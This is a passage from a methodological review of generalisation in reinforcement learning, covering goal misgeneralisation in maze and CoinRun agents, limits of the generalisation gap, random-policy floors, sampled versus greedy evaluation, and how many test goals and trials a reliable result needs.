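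With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from the fixed mixture, agents pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in the corner and key tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so the share needed depends on the task. Longer training helped a little. In the dish task, agents with a share of 0.1% gradually stopped going for the dish when training continued past the usual 200 million steps, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps weren't enough to match most of the regret-based methods.

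All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task with 1% distinguishing levels. The best one, ACCEL, keeps a collection of high-regret levels and makes small random changes to them to create more. When a separate program solved each maze so that ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it succeeded in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 0.001%.

That exact calculation won't be available in most real tasks. The practical version estimates the best possible return from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, which is too low if the agent has never done well there. In the key task, this estimate made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested 122 cheese positions in one maze and found "blind spots", positions that some of the otherwise successful agents couldn't handle.

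When training included no distinguishing levels, the adversary could not find any. ACCEL could still succeed if its random changes were allowed to move the cheese, but the researchers then had to think of that variation and, in effect, add it themselves.

### Which goal an agent learns instead

When several goals fit the training levels equally well, it is hard to guess which one an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with PPO and found that its critic and its policy had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, so the policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

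Even when the goal's position varies, its appearance can be just as ambiguous as a fixed position. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour affected its choice more than shape did.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference in a much larger experiment, where shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour. The agents learned to reach an object, such as a red cross, at a random position in an 8 by 8 maze. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 more trained on one object and then on another. Each agent was then tested on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, for 100 episodes per pair.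 The agents preferred crosses most strongly. The two studies might disagree because they used different objects or different networks.

For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for every object using three quarters of the object pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. An agent's preferences can therefore be quite consistent even though nothing in training rewarded it for choosing between two objects.

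Agents also still valued the colour and shape of their first object after training on a second one with neither feature. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and they valued the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Each agent had only one training run, so the patterns across many agents are better evidence than any single agent's preferences. The order of training seems to matter only modestly, since a model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it.

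Brown and Young varied the objects, not the locations, but their result is a reason to be cautious about correcting an agent with further training. An agent that trains first with the goal always in the corner, and later with the goal in random places, may keep some of its preference for the corner.

### Whether the agent has made a mistake

When the coin is always at the end of the level, the reward doesn't distinguish "get the coin" from "go to the end", so an agent can't fairly be faulted for learning to go to the end. Langosco and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their CoinRun and maze tasks as underspecified, and say the failure is unavoidable if the learning algorithm's inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour.

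The objection is right about what the agent could have known. But a perfect test score still doesn't show that the agent learned to find the goal if neither the training levels nor the test levels distinguish finding the goal from going to the place where it always is.

The objection also doesn't apply to agents that fail even though the training rewards distinguish the intended goal from the one they learn. When a few training mazes had the cheese away from the corner, agents got reward for reaching the cheese and none for reaching the empty corner, yet many still learned to go to the corner. Shah and colleagues give another example, a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but they protect the agent from monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so collecting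 shields was a good policy. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though training had rewarded them for apples and never for shields. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

Armstrong and colleagues try to resolve the ambiguity with extra information. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, collects images, without any rewards, from 50 levels with moved coins and produces two candidate reward functions that both fit the original training levels. In CoinRun, one rewarded reaching the end and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person then picks the right one by looking at an example of each. After further training with the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, compared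 with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without a human choice, got it in 65.42%. Both ACE agents had an advantage over the standard agent because they had practised on levels with moved coins before the test.

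## What the difference between training and test scores measures

The generalisation gap, the difference between training and test scores, measures how much an agent's score drops on new levels, but not how well it scored on the training levels. An agent that fails on every level has no gap. Neither does an agent that always heads for one corner, if its generator always puts the goal there.

Suppose two agents train on the same 100 levels of the 8 by 8 grid and then attempt the same 100 new ones. Agent A solves 95 training levels and 80 new ones, a gap of 0.15. Agent B solves 40 and 38, a gap of 0.02. Ranking them by gap puts B first, although it fails on about three times as many new levels. The test return alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't distinguish A from a third agent that solves 82 training levels and 80 new ones. The two need different remedies, since A would probably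 benefit from more varied training levels, while the third agent hasn't fully learned the levels it already has.

Small gaps like agent B's occur in practice. When Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of each Procgen game, some games had a fairly small gap only because the training and test scores were both poor. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) found the same in agents whose training method generates its own levels. These agents did well on levels like the generated ones but badly on both the original training levels and the test levels.

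Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random probably has a gap of 0. They recommend comparing algorithms by test performance, and using the gap to break ties or to reassure someone who needs an agent to perform the same in use as in training. That reassurance is of little use for agent B, which fails consistently in both training and testing.

The gap between training and test scores also depends on which score is used. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) rewarded some agents only for visiting varied places in 200 training mazes. The gap in their exploration scores was 1.7%, compared with 38.8% for agents rewarded for reaching the cheese in each maze. But the exploring agents learned to avoid the cheese, because reaching it ends the episode.

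### The random floor

A return of 3 might be excellent in one game and no better than chance in another. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes comparing the training and test scores with a random floor, which takes minutes to measure and is the return of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels.

Researchers already scale scores in similar ways. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) sets a random policy's score to 0 and the best policy's to 1, estimating each from 2,000 episodes. For Procgen, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues set the bottom of each game's scale to the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen. Both methods use fixed constants, whereas Keshari measures one floor on the training levels and another on the test levels, so that each can be subtracted from the matching return.

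Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels in each of eight Procgen games, for 8 million steps, and tested them on 100 held-out levels. Each game had six training runs, three with each of two image-processing networks. Each trained agent played 384 episodes on each set of levels, and a random policy played the same draws of levels. The same agents used both sampled play, which draws each action from the policy's probabilities as in training, and greedy play, which always takes the most probable action.

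| Game | Random floor | Sampled play | Greedy play |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

On the held-out levels, returns from sampled play were significantly above the floor in StarPilot, FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball, after a correction for testing eight games. The results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive, although all six runs scored above the floor in both.

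Miner and Heist show why the floor matters. In Miner, the agent digs for diamonds while avoiding falling boulders, and in Heist it collects keys in a maze to reach a locked gem. Under sampled play, the gap between training and test scores is almost identical in the two games.

| Game and policy | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner, random | 1.24 | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| Miner, sampled | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
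| Miner, greedy | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Heist, random | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| Heist, sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Heist, greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Heist, sampled, after 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

In Miner, the agent with sampled actions scores 6.24 points above random play on training levels and 4.76 above it on held-out levels, so it keeps about three quarters of its advantage. In Heist, the agent scores 0.88 above random play on training levels and 0.27 below it on held-out levels, and neither difference is statistically significant. Heist gives 10 points for the gem and nothing otherwise, so the agent solved about 29% of the held-out levels and random play about 32%. Given the uncertainty, the agent could still solve up to about three more held-out levels in 100 than random play.

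Longer training didn't help in Heist. After 25 million steps, the agents solved about 69% of the training levels but still only 30% of the held-out ones. The longer runs also used 256 parallel simulators instead of 16 and made far fewer updates to the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training time. The agents beat random play only on the levels they had trained on.

Zisselman and colleagues reached 74% on unseen Heist levels after training on 200 levels, so the levels themselves don't explain the gap between training and test scores. They trained several reward-seeking agents and one explorer. At test time, the program takes the reward-seekers' action when they agree and otherwise explores until it reaches a place where they may agree again.

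Comparing gaps can also make a method look better when neither method beats chance. After 25 million steps in Heist, one of Keshari's two networks had a gap of 4.47 and the other 3.41, a statistically significant reduction of about a quarter. But their held-out returns were about 2.7 and 3.3, and neither was clearly different from the chance level of 3.15.

Keshari's agents were weak by the usual standards, because they trained for eight million steps, about a third of the usual amount for easy levels, and without a standard rescaling of rewards. The figures for Miner or CoinRun may therefore not describe fully trained agents. The Heist result is more reliable, since it persisted at 25 million steps. Six runs per game are too few to settle moderate effects, and Keshari wrote the plan for the statistical tests after seeing initial results. The study also covers only one algorithm and half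 of Procgen's games.

Random play is also a low baseline. In CoinRun, it scores 3.28 on the held-out levels, while the policy that never sees the screen scores 5, presumably by running and jumping to the right. Keshari's agents scored 5.72, well above random play but only a little above that policy.

### Sampled and greedy actions

The Miner agents score five times as high as random play when they sample their actions and half as high when they play greedily. All six runs beat random play with sampling and fell short of it with greedy play, using the same network weights on the same levels. Greedy play has the smaller gap between training and test scores, 0.61 against 1.55, because it does no better than random play even on the training levels.

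Sampling actions isn't always better than greedy play, which scored higher in all six FruitBot runs, probably because a random action can steer the robot into a wall. In StarPilot, where the policies were closest to deterministic, the two rules gave similar scores. No single correction converts one rule's scores into the other's, so a study has to state which rule it used.

A greedy agent can do worse than chance by getting stuck. Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar maze slightly prefers to go right in one cell and left in the cell to its right. If it acts greedily, it moves back and forth between the two cells until time runs out, whereas sampling its actions soon gets it out of the loop. A random policy also wastes many moves, but it sometimes reaches the goal.

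*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simple case in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name it, losing a point for each wrong guess and trying again until it is right. The agent can learn the answer for every training picture, so always giving its best guess is optimal in training. On a new picture its best guess may be wrong, and an agent that keeps repeating a wrong guess never finishes.

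Suppose the agent thinks a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2, that these probabilities are accurate, and that an episode allows 20 guesses. Always guessing "shirt" costs nothing 80% of the time and 20 points otherwise, for an average return of −4. If the agent instead guesses label i with probability qᵢ each time, and pᵢ is the probability that label i is correct, the average number of guesses it needs is

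$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

when there is no limit on guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy without memory makes qᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Here that means guessing "shirt" two thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 guesses on average and gives a return of about −0.8. An agent that remembers its wrong guess and switches does better still, with −0.2. All three policies can have the same perfect score in training, so the differences between them appear only on new pictures.

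Standard training does little to encourage such caution. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on only 50 mazes, its test return fell during training and ended below that of the initial random policy.

Another possible explanation is that several of Procgen's 15 actions often do the same thing. If a policy gives probability 0.2 to each of three equivalent "left" actions and 0.25 to "up", the total probability of going left is 0.6, but greedy play goes up. Keshari tested this explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the largest. This changed the choice in 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but the scores didn't improve. In Miner the return was 0.47, against 0.60 for ordinary greedy play. The result makes getting stuck the more likely explanation, though the experiment didn't test it directly.

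The duplicate actions also undermine a common check on training. Researchers sometimes use a policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities, to judge whether it has settled on a strategy. By Keshari's cut-offs, the policies in six of the eight games counted as unsettled, but sampled play was clearly above the floor in four of those six. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects.

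### Test scores in published code

Keshari also read the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to see how they test their agents. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all of these sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents (those that, like PPO, adjust the policy directly). Nine of them don't explicitly specify sampling in the code that runs the test: three inherit it from a default setting, and six use the same sampling code as in training. The twelfth project trains on the full range of levels and has no held-out test.

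Comparing training and test scores is fair if the agent samples its actions on both sets of levels, and Keshari doesn't claim that any published result is wrong. Comparing scores across papers is riskier, because some projects sample actions by default and others use greedy actions, so their scores may reflect very different behaviour.

Six of the eleven projects report a running average as their test score. A separate worker plays held-out levels while training continues, and the code averages the worker's recent episodes. The agent doesn't learn from these episodes, but its network keeps changing while they accumulate. If its success rate rises steadily from 50% to 70% over the averaging window, the reported score is about 60%, although the final agent solves 70% of levels. If the agent gets worse near the end, the average overstates its final success rate.

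There is a reasonable case for running averages in other settings. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends reporting the average of the last k training episodes on Atari games, because an agent should perform well while it learns and reporting only its best moment hides unstable learning. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework, found little difference on Atari between training scores and scores from separate evaluation runs, but neither paper's result concerns held-out levels.

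In the six Procgen projects, the training and test scores are both running averages, so they are comparable in most respects. But if an agent gets stuck more often on new levels, its test episodes last longer, so an average over the last 100 test episodes reaches further back in training than an average over the last 100 training episodes. Keshari didn't measure how much running averages differ from tests of a fixed checkpoint. Testing the final checkpoint on both sets avoids this problem but requires some extra episodes.

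### Language models with almost no gap

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also show almost no gap. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the team that counted repeated Sokoban boards) trained small open models on exam-style questions, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then scored both on the test questions. These are the percentages of correct answers for the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B.

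| Benchmark | Before this training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler (mixed mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Training on the test questions gave almost no advantage. This result comes from comparing two models on the same questions, so it measures what a model gains from training on them, whereas the usual generalisation gap compares one model's scores on two sets of questions.

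Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen questions are no longer enough to test generalisation, because the training and test questions are so alike. Another explanation is that a model learns little about particular questions from this kind of training. On MATH, the 7B model scored 73.6% after training on a tenth of the training questions and 74.0% after training on all of them. The reward may mostly make the model better at using what it had already learned. Scoring each model on the questions it trained on, and training some models for much longer, would help distinguish between these explanations.

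Supervised training, in which a model imitates written answers, did produce a large difference. On MATH, the 7B model scored 64.2% after training on the test questions and 42.0% after training on worked solutions to the training questions. But it had scored 68.8% before either kind of training, so both made it worse. That earlier score is the baseline here, in place of a random policy's score.

In a harder test, the team used reinforcement learning to train a model on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems, then tested it on five groups of 80 problems, each less similar to the training set than the last. The 7B model scored 7.25 points higher than its untrained version on the most similar group, but 2.5 points lower on the least similar. A 2.5-point difference on 80 problems is only two problems, so the steady decline in the gain across groups is better evidence than the loss on the last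 group.

In another test, the models had to follow a false rule added to each problem, such as subtracting before multiplying. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%, and the 3B model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one example, the model ignored the new rule and multiplied first. The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the failure, because it lacks the untrained models' scores on the rewritten problems, which might have been just as low.

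A test by difficulty gave weaker results. On a balanced test set, the 7B model trained on the easiest problems solved 50.0% of the hardest ones, and the model trained on the hardest solved 52.5%. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies that each level had 40 problems and that the two models differed by one problem. The 3B models differed more, scoring 32.5% and 47.5% respectively, but the team had chosen which checkpoints to report by their scores on this test set.

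Leaked questions could also explain a small gap. If a model saw both the training and test questions during pretraining on internet text, neither set is new to it. Chen and colleagues argue against leakage by noting that their trained models beat the untrained ones, but a model can still improve on questions it has already seen. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which models with strong benchmark scores did much worse on newer or less widely circulated problems. The untrained model's score and a score on recently written questions are therefore useful additions to the training and test scores.

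### Certificates as an alternative

*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) proposes checking whether an agent makes steady progress towards the goal, as well as whether it arrives. The method applies to a numbered series of tasks that change in a regular way. In one example, a car drives around an obstacle to a goal, and the start and goal both shift by one unit from each task to the next.

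A certificate is a function C(s, i) that gives a number to each state s in task i. It has to meet four conditions on a set of successful demonstrations:

1. It is never negative in safe states.
2. It falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches the goal.
3. Its value at the goal of one task is higher than at the start of the next.
4. It is negative in every unsafe state, such as a collision.

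For the 8 by 8 grid, suppose the goal moves one column to the right from each task to the next, with tasks numbered 0 to 7. Then

$$C(s, i) = d(s, i) + 15\,(7 - i)$$

works, where d is the number of moves from the agent's cell to the goal. Each move along a shortest route lowers C by 1. The goal of task i has the value 15(7 − i), and since no cell is more than 14 moves from a goal, every start in the next task has a lower value.

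An agent that steps back and forth between two cells breaks the second condition on half of its moves. An agent that takes one wrong step and then reaches the goal breaks it once. The violations therefore show where an agent went wrong, which a success rate doesn't. However, harmless detours also count as violations.

A neural network learns the certificate from a planner's demonstrations on the first few tasks. Subramanian and colleagues trained on four or five tasks with simulated cars and robot arms, then ran each agent on six to 15 later tasks and counted how often it violated the conditions. Agents with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks.

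If a certificate meets all four conditions, every demonstration reaches its goal safely, because a number that starts at C and falls by at least ε per step can stay non-negative for at most C/ε steps. This mathematical guarantee covers only the demonstrations, which a planner has already solved, not a new agent on a new task. The network is trained to meet the conditions but may not do so, and it is used on tasks with higher numbers than any it trained on. An agent's violations could therefore result from the certificate's own failure to generalise.

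Many of the tests described so far don't meet these assumptions. The simulator has to be deterministic, entering an unsafe state has to end the attempt, and the tasks have to form a regular series. Random seeds that scatter goals around a grid don't provide such a series. The approach also needs a planner that can already solve the training tasks. Subramanian and colleagues present it as a less demanding alternative to testing on many new tasks, but they don't show that violations on a few tasks predict success on many.

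## How many test goals a result needs

A test score is an estimate, because a test set is only a sample of the possible goals. The agent has a true success rate over all the goals the generator can produce, and the researcher measures its success on M of them. With a fixed start cell, the 8 by 8 grid has only 63 possible goals, so the researcher can test them all. A robot arm's goal can be anywhere in a region of space, and two test sets drawn from that region can give different scores.

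### The precision of a success rate

Suppose the generator draws the M test goals independently, the agent attempts each goal once, and its true success rate is p. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

For an agent with a true success rate of 0.8, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.20 with 4 test goals, 0.057 with 50 and 0.04 with 100. The measured rate is within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so this agent will usually score between 0.72 and 0.88 on 100 goals. Halving the standard error takes four times as many goals.

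The formula fails when the agent solves every goal, because a measured rate of 1 gives a standard error of 0. An exact interval avoids this problem. An agent with success rate p solves all M goals with probability pᴹ, and the lower end of the usual 95% interval is the value of p that makes this probability 2.5%, or 0.025 to the power 1/M. For four successes out of four, the lower end is 0.40, so a perfect score on four goals is compatible with an agent that fails on more than half of all goals. It is 0.83 for 20 out of 20 and 0.96 for 100 out of 100. In the study that counted repeated Sokoban boards, the best language models that Chen and colleagues trained solved all 134 unseen games in ALFWorld, which gives a lower end of 0.97. Kim and colleagues tested one of their running robots in only three directions.

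### Repeated episodes at one goal

Testing an agent several times on the same goal helps only if the outcome can vary. Nothing in the grid is random after the start, so an agent that always takes its most probable action will repeat the same trajectory. If it attempts four goals 25 times each and always succeeds, its 100 successes count as only four independent results. The lower end of the confidence interval is then 0.40, rather than the 0.96 that 100 independent successes would give.

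Fifty starting states can also amount to a single goal. In each LIBERO task, the robot model starts once from each of 50 states. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) examines the ten tasks in which the robot must pick up a named object. In six of them the object is in the same place in all 50 states, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. The models X-VLA and π0.5 each succeeded about 98% of the time from these states when they carried out ten actions between observations.

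Ide and colleagues then moved the object by 4 to 12 cm and kept only positions where a third model succeeded at least 75% of the time, as evidence that the task was still possible. X-VLA succeeded on 22.1% of these tests and π0.5 on 89.5%. A score of 98% over 500 episodes has a binomial standard error of about 0.6 points, but those episodes cover little more than one object position per task.

### Variation between runs, goals and episodes

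Most studies train several agents and test them all on the same goals. Suppose there are R training runs, M goals and K episodes for each run on each goal. The score of run r on goal g in episode k is

$$Y_{rgk} = \mu + a_r + b_g + c_{rg} + e_{rgk}$$

Here μ is the average over all runs and goals, a is how much better or worse than average this run's agent is, and b is how easy the goal is. The interaction, c, is how much better or worse this agent does on this goal than expected from a and b, and e is the random variation from the single episode. The standard deviations of these four terms are s_run, s_goal, s_inter and s_ep.

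The variances of independent terms add up, and averaging n independent draws divides a variance by n. The experiment contains R draws of a, M of b, RM of c and RMK of e, so the variance of the mean score is

$$\frac{s_{run}^2}{R} + \frac{s_{goal}^2}{M} + \frac{s_{inter}^2}{RM} + \frac{s_{ep}^2}{RMK}$$

Only the number of goals reduces the second term. Extra runs don't, because every run faces the same goals.

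Take invented standard deviations of 0.10 for runs, 0.30 for goals, 0.20 for the interaction and 0.20 for episodes. Together they fit an agent that succeeds about three quarters of the time. With five runs, five goals and ten episodes each, the variance is

$$0.002 + 0.018 + 0.0016 + 0.00016 \approx 0.0218$$

and its square root, the standard error, is 0.148. The goals contribute 83% of the variance. The table compares this design with some alternatives. The last column is the error bar a researcher would typically get by averaging each run's scores, taking the standard deviation of those averages and dividing by √R.

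| Runs | Goals | Episodes per goal | Standard error | Error bar across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.148 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 0.147 | 0.060 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 0.138 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 0.055 | 0.046 |

Training four times as many agents halves the error bar but lowers the standard error only from 0.148 to 0.138. Running ten times as many episodes barely changes the standard error. The first and fourth designs both use 250 episodes, but the fourth spreads them over 50 goals, which cuts the standard error by more than half.

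With five goals, an error bar calculated from the spread between runs is much too small, because an easy set of goals raises every run's average by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. This calculation is common. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) follows the usual procedure for the OGBench benchmark and averages each run's score over goals and episodes before computing any statistics. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), on a robot model, states explicitly that its "±" describes how a difference varies across three training seeds, not the uncertainty of any model's success rate.

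The standard deviations differ by task, but a researcher can estimate them in a pilot by testing a few runs several times on the same goals.

### Claims about these goals and claims about the region

The error bar of 0.061 is correct for a claim about the method's average performance on these five goals over training runs, because the goals are equally difficult each time the agent is retrained. For a claim about all the goals in the region, the standard error is 0.148.

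*OGBench* (2024) shows the difference because it reports results for each goal. Its agents learn only from recorded behaviour, and each task has five fixed test goals. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for three learning methods (CRL, QRL and HIQL) over eight training runs. The last column also gives the standard deviation between runs.

| Task and method | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Average |
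|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a medium maze, CRL | 84 | 80 | 43 | 5 | 87 | 60 ± 4 |
| Point in a giant maze, QRL | 98 | 92 | 68 | 66 | 19 | 68 ± 7 |
| Point in a giant maze, HIQL | 0 | 72 | 32 | 60 | 66 | 46 ± 9 |

A standard deviation of 4 points over eight runs gives CRL's average a standard error of 1.4 points. If the five goals had been drawn at random from the maze, the spread between their scores would give a standard error of about 16 points. The goals are a fixed set, so the second figure is only a rough guide to how much the average might change with other goals.

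A small fixed set of test goals is acceptable when the results aren't meant to generalise to other goals. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) treats the five goals of each OGBench environment as five separate tasks, each with its own reward, so the agent is tested on the same goal it trained for.

Picking a few goals because they are hard also makes sense. In OGBench's largest puzzle, a robot arm presses buttons on a 4 by 6 board, and each press also changes the colour of the neighbouring buttons. The board has about 16.8 million possible states. At least one of the five test goals requires 24 presses, the most that any goal on this board can need. An agent that solves this goal can handle a very long sequence of presses, but the average success rate over the five goals is a poor estimate of the average over all 16.8 million.

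Fixed goals also help compare two methods. If both are tested on the same five goals and each goal is equally hard for both, goal difficulty cancels out of the difference between their results. With the invented numbers and five runs per method, the standard error of that difference is 0.087 on shared goals and 0.209 on separately drawn ones.

Testing two systems on the same scenes can make a small improvement easier to detect. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) compares an ordinary robot policy with a system that hands risky-looking scenes to a specialist policy, using the same 1,000 scenes in RoboTwin, a simulator of a two-armed robot. The failure rate fell from 14.4% to 13.3%, because 19 failures became successes and eight successes became failures. From these counts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points.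 With a separate set of 1,000 scenes for each system, it would be about 1.5 points, which is larger than the improvement. Sharing scenes helps unusually much here because the two systems use the same policy in 876 of them.

Testing two methods on the same goals doesn't cancel out goal difficulty if different goals are hard for each method. In the giant maze, QRL beats HIQL by 98 points on the first goal and loses by 47 on the fifth. Its average lead is about 23 points, but if the goals were a random sample, the standard error of that lead would also be about 23 points. HIQL could come out ahead on a different set of five goals.

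### Drawing and placing the goals

A researcher who can test only a few goals per run can draw new ones for each run. With five runs and five goals each, the test covers 25 goals, and the standard error in the invented example falls from 0.148 to 0.086. The error bar across runs also becomes correct, because the variation between runs now includes variation from the choice of goals. The drawback is that nobody can tell whether a low score in one run comes from a bad agent or from hard goals. In a comparison of two methods, the first run of each should share one set of goals, the second run of each another set, and so on.

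Spreading the goals out can also improve precision. The agent from an earlier section that trained only on goals in the left half of the grid reaches, averaged over all starts, every goal in columns 1 to 5 and almost none in columns 6 to 8. Its true success rate over the 64 goal cells is 0.63. Testing it from every start on eight random goals gives a result with a standard error of about 0.16, because the sample may contain too many goals from the left. Testing it on one random goal from each column gives 0.63 every time. This method, called stratified sampling, divides the region into parts and draws goals from each. It works best when success varies between the parts but not much within them.

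Evenly spaced goals, such as the block centres in Kim and colleagues' robot-arm tests, also cover a region well, but the spacing can coincide with a pattern in the agent's behaviour. The same agent would score 0.75 on goals in columns 1, 3, 5 and 7, but about 0.51 on goals in columns 2, 4, 6 and 8. Choosing a random position within each part of the region reduces this risk.

If failures are rare, a researcher can test more often where they are likely and correct for it afterwards. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement* did this with a real robot that puts a banana on a plate, using a model to predict which starting positions were risky and testing those more often. Each trial's weight was the position's normal probability divided by the probability with which the test chose it. This method can estimate a low failure rate more precisely than ordinary trials, but here the weights were so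 uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

### Scores for each goal

Publishing the score for each goal requires no extra testing and prevents misreadings. In one of OGBench's larger mazes, a method named GCIQL averages 31%, with a standard deviation between runs of only 2 points. It reached one goal 98% of the time, another 56% of the time, and the other three never, but a reader who saw only the average might think it reached any goal about a third of the time. With a hundred goals, a map of successes and failures is easier to read than a table. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such a map to find their agents' blind spots.

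The score on the worst goal matters if failure on any goal would be serious, but it tends to understate the agent's true success rate there. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on each of 100 goals, and the researcher runs ten episodes per goal. The worst goal will probably score 40% or 50% by chance. The researcher can run new episodes on the few worst goals and report only the new results. If a goal still scores 40% over 100 new episodes, the agent has a real weakness there.

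### Test goals in current benchmarks

These are the numbers of test cases in some widely used benchmarks and the number of episodes each trained agent plays on each case.

| Benchmark | Test cases | Episodes on each |
|---|---|---|
| OGBench | 5 goals per task | 150 |
| Meta-World MT10 and MT50 | 50 goal locations per task | 1 |
| LIBERO | 50 starting states per task | 1 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 10,030 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks | 1 |

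OGBench's 150 episodes consist of 50 at each of the last three checkpoints. The agent usually acts deterministically in these tests, so the episodes can differ only because of the checkpoint or randomness in the simulator. Eight runs of a method produce 6,000 episodes across five goals. The Meta-World figures come from McLean and colleagues, who trained ten agents per method, for a total of 500 episodes per task.

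With the invented standard deviations from above, the OGBench design has a standard error of 0.142, while the Meta-World design has a standard error of 0.054 and uses a twelfth as many episodes. This comparison treats the two designs only as estimates for a whole region of goals. *OGBench* suggests that researchers could save computation by running about 20 episodes per goal, which would lose very little precision. Using the saved episodes to test new goals would improve precision a lot.

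LIBERO-Plus takes the opposite approach to OGBench, with one attempt at each of 10,030 task versions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 solved 8,027 versions, or 80.0%, with a standard error of 0.4 points. One attempt per version can't show whether the model would solve that version again, but it is the most efficient way to estimate the average success rate. Because the versions come from only 40 tasks, the small standard error doesn't apply to new tasks.

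Language-model agents usually face more cases than OGBench's, such as the 128 seeds in the usual test for the image version of Sokoban.

### How many trials a robot comparison needs

Trials on real robots are slow. According to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), researchers typically run 10 to 60 per condition. A 2026 survey of 113 papers on robot hands, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found 39 that state the number of real trials per condition. The median was 15 and the most common number was 10. Of the 89 papers with a real-robot experiment, 19 give no number at all.

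Ten trials can support only very coarse claims. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark that runs ten episodes per task, gives a 95% interval of about ±30 points for a single task when the success rate is near 50%. It therefore reports averages over all tasks, and recommends at least 100 episodes per task for claims about one task or for differences under 10 points.

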